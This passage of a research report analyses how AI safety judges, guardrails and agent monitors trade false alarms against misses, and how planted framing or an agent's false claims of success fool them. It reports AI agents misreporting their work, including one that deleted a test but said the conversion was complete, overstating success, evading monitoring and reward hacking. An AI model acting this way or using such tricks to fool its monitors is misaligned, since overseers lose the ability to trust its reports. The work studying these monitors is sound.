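| Majority view, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| False authority, preferences | 64% | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| False authority, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

The examples worked best on preferences and the self-check on chemistry. None of the remedies did much about answer order.

The examples may have taught the judges to pick whichever answer the majority rejected. The judges' average accuracy on the preference set was 64% without a planted majority claim, but 74% with the claim and the examples. The planted majority always favoured the wrong answer, in both the examples and the test, so a judge could score well by choosing the opposite.

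Training seems to have had a similar side effect in JudgeBiasBench. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on examples with planted biases, which cut the share of correct verdicts it lost to those biases from 26.9% to 10.8%. But the trained judge was then more accurate with the misleading cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). A judge that ignored the cues should have scored about the same on both, so this one probably learned to count them against an answer. A safety judge trained this way to distrust disclaimers might flag a harmless chemistry lesson because it came with a safety warning.

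### Reassuring and alarming text

A test of suspicion needs examples labelled as harmful or harmless, with planted text that pushes the judge towards flagging in some cases and away from it in others. Preference tests can't show whether a judge leans towards flagging, because the judge has to pick one of two answers. Measuring consistency can't show it either, because a judge that flagged everything would be perfectly consistent.

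In an early safety test that still used pairs, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025, *Safer or Luckier?*) showed 11 older judges the same text twice, once with an apology in front, and asked which version was safer. One text was a set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and the added apology included a refusal to respond. The versions should have tied, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology. Most of the other judges also tended to choose it, though Command R preferred the version without it.

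Zhou, Ye and colleagues used harm labels. They added reassuring text to 300 harmful replies and alarming text to 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. The next table gives the largest effect of any added text, as a share of the verdicts each judge had originally got right.

| Judge | Harmful replies newly passed | Refusals newly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.9% |
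| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The large effects were all cases of judges missing harmful replies. Llama Guard 4 passed harmful replies when a preface presented them as material for a university course. GPT-4o-mini passed them when they began with a perfunctory refusal, and a majority vote over three runs lowered the rate of these misses only slightly, to 18.2%. Giving the same model a shorter grading prompt with an instruction to ignore tone and framing cut the rate to 1.7%.

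The reasoning guardrail, gpt-oss-safeguard, changed no more verdicts when a bias was planted than when the same input was repeated. That is a good result for a reasoning judge, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well with only 16 output tokens, too few to reason in writing. The test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other training.

It is also weak evidence that alarming words cause few false alarms, because a refusal contains little that a judge could mistake for harmful instructions, even after a preamble about weapons. A harder test would add the same preamble to a harmless answer, such as one about cleaning products. Some reassuring text also made judges stricter. A disclaimer led Claude to flag ten harmful replies it had missed, and the same disclaimer on a harmless answer might have caused a false alarm.

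*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead added a sentence to the judge's instructions about what the scores would mean for the model under evaluation. When told that low scores would lead to retraining, a 32B judge trained on R1's reasoning flagged 26.0% of subtly harmful answers, down from 33.1%, and 6.0% of safe answers, down from 9.4%. Its ability to tell harmful answers from safe ones (d') stayed at about 0.9 while its threshold for flagging (c) rose from 0.88 to 1.10, so the judge had only become more lenient.

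Two judges without written reasoning shifted about as much as the reasoning judge, so reasoning gave little protection. The written reasoning didn't reveal the shift either, since a keyword search of the judge's 4,560 chains of thought under these conditions found no mention of the consequences.

Longer reasoning helped in *Gaming the Judge* (2026), where judges decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The researchers rewrote the agents' explanations to claim progress that hadn't happened, without changing what the agents did. The false claims raised the share of failed tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted as complete by about 36% with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens and by 22% with 8,000. These appear to be relative increases. The benefit faded at larger budgets when the explanations merely sounded confident.

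In the same study, strongly warning judges about manipulation or hiding all of the agent's reasoning also made them harder to fool, but it lowered the share of truly completed tasks they recognised by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly make judges stricter. They report only the change in misses for longer thinking, so it may have made judges better at telling completed tasks from failed ones, or just stricter.

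## Monitors of AI agents and moderation in use

A guardrail usually judges one prompt or one answer. A monitor of an AI agent may have to judge a hundred actions, along with what the agent saw and the reasoning it wrote. Extra thinking could help a monitor more than a guardrail because there is more to check, but it could also cause more false alarms, since a long record gives the monitor more chances to find something that looks suspicious.

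### Judging a record of actions

Single actions are often ambiguous. Deleting a software test, for instance, could be routine tidying or a way to hide a failure. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a coding agent that was converting a project's tests and deleted one it couldn't convert. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary to the user listed the conversion as complete. A monitor had to compare the reasoning with the summary to notice the problem.

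Serious misbehaviour is also rare. In 8,600 real coding sessions, Zhang found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring in around 2% each. When misbehaviour is this rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even if it rarely flags a harmless session.

Repeated checks make false alarms more disruptive. Suppose a monitor must approve every action, and each harmless action has an independent 1% chance of being blocked. A chatbot user would lose one message in a hundred on average, but an agent on a 100-step task would have about a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once. A monitor that reviews the whole record afterwards avoids these interruptions, but it can't stop a harmful action before it happens.

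### More compute for the monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that varied how much reasoning a monitor does. Across 13 tests, the monitors had to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, which included both misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, and harmless properties, such as whether the agent had relied on a hint.

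The researchers scored monitors with g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25 on average. Unlike F1, the measure doesn't change just because misbehaviour becomes rarer.

Several monitors, run at different levels of reasoning effort, read the output of the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better at higher effort, which uses more test-time compute. OpenAI's summary doesn't say whether the monitors caught more misbehaviour or raised fewer false alarms.

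The combined score can hide a large increase in suspicion. For example, a monitor might catch 70% of misbehaviour and pass 95% of harmless cases at low effort, for a score of 0.67. At high effort it might catch 90% and pass 80%, which raises the score to 0.72 but quadruples false alarms from 5% to 20%. A monitor that caught 76% of misbehaviour with no extra false alarms would also score 0.72.

In a comparison involving o4-mini, the score rose faster with monitoring effort when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. This is likely because the chain of thought often reveals the agent's intentions, which a careful monitor can pick up. A monitor that sees only actions may still have to guess, however long it thinks.

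The agent's own reasoning can also make a monitor more accurate, even if the monitor doesn't think for longer. Agents that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and asking them follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", gave the monitor more useful reasoning to read.

OpenAI's full paper on these experiments, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), reports low pass rates for harmless cases in several tests, partly because of ambiguous labels. It also notes that false alarms had not been a large bottleneck on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. Both could be true, since tests tend to concentrate on borderline cases and most real coding work is routine. But the remark doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so other operators can't use it to predict their own.

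### Checking whether an agent finished its task

*OSReward* tests judges on a related question, whether an agent completed a task on a computer or phone. Its 1,019 records come from web, mobile, Windows and Ubuntu tasks and have up to 100 steps each. Three people labelled each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges read the instruction, the agent's text for every step and the last five screenshots.

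The benchmark treats success as the positive label, so its "false positives" are failed tasks that a judge accepts. If we count a verdict of failure as a flag, these are misses, and a high rate of them means the judge is lenient. A false alarm is then a completed task that the judge rejects.

Most of the 27 judges were lenient. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted nearly all completed tasks but also accepted 40% of the failed ones. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It rejected 27% of completed tasks and accepted only 8% of failed ones.

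The next table shows how accuracy changed when *OSReward* gave the same judge a higher thinking setting.

| Judge | Change in setting | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking off → on | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Thinking off → on | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra-high → maximum effort | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra-high → maximum effort | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium → high effort | 0.5 points |
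| GPT-5.5 | High → extra-high effort | 0.9 points |

The paper concludes that thinking helps less as judges get stronger. That may be right, but the table only weakly supports it. The two Qwen judges went from no thinking to some, while the Claude judges went from a lot of thinking to slightly more. The strongest judges might have gained much more from their first thousand tokens of reasoning than from their last thousand.

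GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 88.99% at medium effort to 89.50% at high and 90.36% at extra-high, a total gain of about 14 correct verdicts out of 1,019. For comparison, rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, though these changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

The sweep reports only accuracy, so GPT-5.5 could have become stricter, more lenient or simply better. Qwen3-VL-8B, however, rejected only 0.2% of completed tasks without thinking, so fewer false alarms could have added at most about 0.1 points to its accuracy. Nearly all of its 2.8-point gain must come from catching more failures, which means thinking lowered its miss rate by around five points. Thinking may also have raised its false alarms.

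Judges were more lenient with longer records. On OSWorld, another set of computer tasks, the rate at which eight judges accepted failures rose from 0.20 to 0.37 once a record passed 16 steps, and their accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57. According to the paper, this happened because five final screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes by OSWorld's automatic checkers, since even the best judges disagreed with existing checkers on about a quarter of desktop tasks.

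The agent's own account also strongly influenced the verdicts. When the researchers removed the text describing each step, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw made little difference. A confident claim of success can easily mislead a judge that depends so much on the agent's account, and thinking for longer won't necessarily expose the false claim.

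On 284 of the hardest records, the best judge was 69.7% accurate, about the same as a judge that rejected everything. Two judges given the same evidence erred in opposite directions: Qwen3-VL-8B missed 92% of the failures in this set, while GPT-5.2 rejected 70% of the completed tasks.

Training can move a judge between these extremes. The researchers trained their own judges, OS-Shepherd, first on examples of good judging and then with reinforcement learning on failures that looked like successes. The first stage produced most of the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning left the judges' ability to tell failures from successes about the same but made them stricter, so they caught more failures and rejected more completed tasks. These judges write only a short explanation before the verdict, so the added strictness didn't require long reasoning.

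### How widely false alarms vary

Results differ much more between guardrails than between any of the thinking settings above. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. The robot received 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones disguised with five kinds of jailbreak.

The table gives results for some of the guardrails, with misses averaged over the five attacks and d' calculated from the two error rates.

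| Guardrail and what it checks | False alarms | Misses | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction | 2.7% | 40.0% | 2.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction and image | 1.7% | 54.5% | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, finished plan | 21.7% | 44.4% | 0.9 |
| AgentSpec, every action | 3.4% | 80.5% | 1.0 |
| RoboSafe, every action | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.1 |

RoboSafe missed few dangerous tasks, but it stopped almost as large a share of safe ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. The robot completed 65% of safe tasks with no guardrail and 11% with RoboSafe.

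RoboSafe was also the slowest guardrail in the test. It uses a language model to reason about every action and took about 23 seconds per task, while each version of Llama Guard took less than one. The two systems differ in almost everything else, so this comparison doesn't show that more reasoning causes more suspicion. Wang and colleagues blame RoboSafe's safety rules, which a language model writes, for being too sensitive in harmless situations. Checking every action also gives RoboSafe many chances to stop a safe task.

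The Llama Guard rows are a fairer comparison because the model stays the same. Its false alarms rose from 2.7% to 21.7% when it read the robot's finished plan instead of the instruction, and its misses rose slightly too. A plan to heat a pan or pick up a knife may look dangerous without the purpose behind it. Adding an image lowered false alarms, perhaps because a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous instruction seem harmless. Changing a judge's input can therefore make it much more or less suspicious without changing how much it reasons.

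*TRACE* found a similar spread among guardrails for chatbots. PolyGuard-8B had a false-alarm rate of 9.1% and a miss rate of 9.6% on prompts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which is designed around reasoning, was fairly balanced on chatbots' answers, with 14.8% false alarms and 10.6% misses. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons, but it missed harmful material considerably more often than it flagged harmless material.

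Two published errors show that the reasoning guardrail gpt-oss-safeguard can be both too strict and too lenient. It flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, but passed crude sexual material because it judged the surrounding comic story harmless.

*TRACE* also tested guardrails on the reasoning that chatbots write before they answer. The 18 guardrails had an average F1 of 66.3 on reasoning, compared with 75.8 on prompts and 70.5 on answers. Many of them were trained only on prompts and answers, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the drop. An agent's record is likely to be similarly hard to judge, because it mixes plans, abandoned ideas and actions.

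Neither benchmark can isolate the effect of reasoning, because the guardrails differ in other ways too. YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, for instance, share a base model, but YuFeng's training set had 2.8 million examples and Qwen3Guard's had 1.19 million. The guardrails also use different definitions of harm. An operator can use such rankings to choose a product, but they can't show how that product would behave with more or less reasoning.

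### What gpt-oss-safeguard's scores show

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two guardrails with the models they came from and with Safety Reasoner, the company's internal judge. In the hardest test, each model had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted as wrong if any of its labels was wrong.

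| Judge | All policies right | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The rule is strict enough that a judge can score below 50% even if it is usually right on each policy. With ten policies and independent errors, a judge that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right on only 48% of texts.

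All six judges reason, so their scores don't show whether reasoning helps. Training in policy labelling did help, raising the larger model's score on the hardest test by almost 14 points and the smaller one's by more than 11. The larger guardrail had little advantage over the smaller one on the two public tests.

OpenAI doesn't report moderation scores by effort level or split F1 into false alarms and misses. Operators who want to know whether high effort makes the guardrail more suspicious have to test it themselves.

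According to the report, well-trained classifiers can still outperform the guardrail, and reasoning takes too much time and computation to run easily on everything a large platform carries. The report also warns that the guardrail's chain of thought can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it was asked to apply. So a moderator who reads the reasoning should check any rule it cites against the actual policy.

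### Fast filters before slow reasoning

Because reasoning takes a lot of compute, companies often reserve it for selected cases. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, high-recall classifiers to find relevant content, then uses Safety Reasoner to review what they flag. Some reviews run in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait but OpenAI can still step in.

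OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies and uses a relatively large amount of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. Users might well see more refusals in the first weeks and blame the extra reasoning when the stricter policy is the cause.

Anthropic uses a two-stage monitor that checks each of an agent's actions before it is carried out, in place of human approval. The first stage outputs a single token, either "block" or "allow". If the output is "block", the model reasons in writing before it makes the final decision. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages, which Anthropic removes. This should make it harder for a persuasive explanation to change the decision, but the monitor also loses text that might have explained a harmless action.

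Two secondary accounts give error rates for this system, which is part of "auto mode" in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Claude Almanac's *auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate on real traffic of about 8.5% for the first stage, which the reasoning stage cuts to about 0.4%. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* also gives 0.4% for the full system, from a test on 10,000 real internal requests.

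At these rates, the first stage would flag about 850 of 10,000 harmless requests, and the reasoning stage would clear all but 40 of those. This is the clearest figure from actual use showing that reasoning can reduce false alarms. It is consistent with the on/off test of Llama-8B, where reasoning cleared far more harmless items than it newly flagged.

However, the design allows no other result. The reasoning stage receives only actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't add any. If the same model had reasoned about the other 9,150 requests, it might have flagged some of them. The 0.4% rate therefore shows that the two stages work well together, but not how suspicious the reasoning judge would be on its own.

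For the same reason, the second stage can only add misses. besthub.dev reports that the full system missed 17% of 52 over-eager actions by the agent and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. To judge whether reasoning was worth the added misses, an operator would also need the first stage's own miss rate. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

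Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If each action carried that risk independently, an agent would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block in 100 actions. With the first stage alone, the chance would be 83% after 20 actions. The reasoning stage may therefore determine whether people leave such a monitor switched on.

A less selective monitor could create a lot of work for reviewers. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models caught about 98% of it but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 60% of their flags were wrong. If 2% of the logs contained reward hacking, a false-alarm rate of only 3% would produce that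 ratio.

<!-- Note for the editor: S2 (the Monitoring Monitorability paper) is not used as a source here. The researcher's tool refused its arXiv copy as "not to be used", and nothing confirms that the OpenAI-hosted copy is exempt. The g-mean² definition and the paragraph naming that paper rest on the section brief; the rest of that part rests on S1. If the copy is cleared, monitor-level detail can be added. -->
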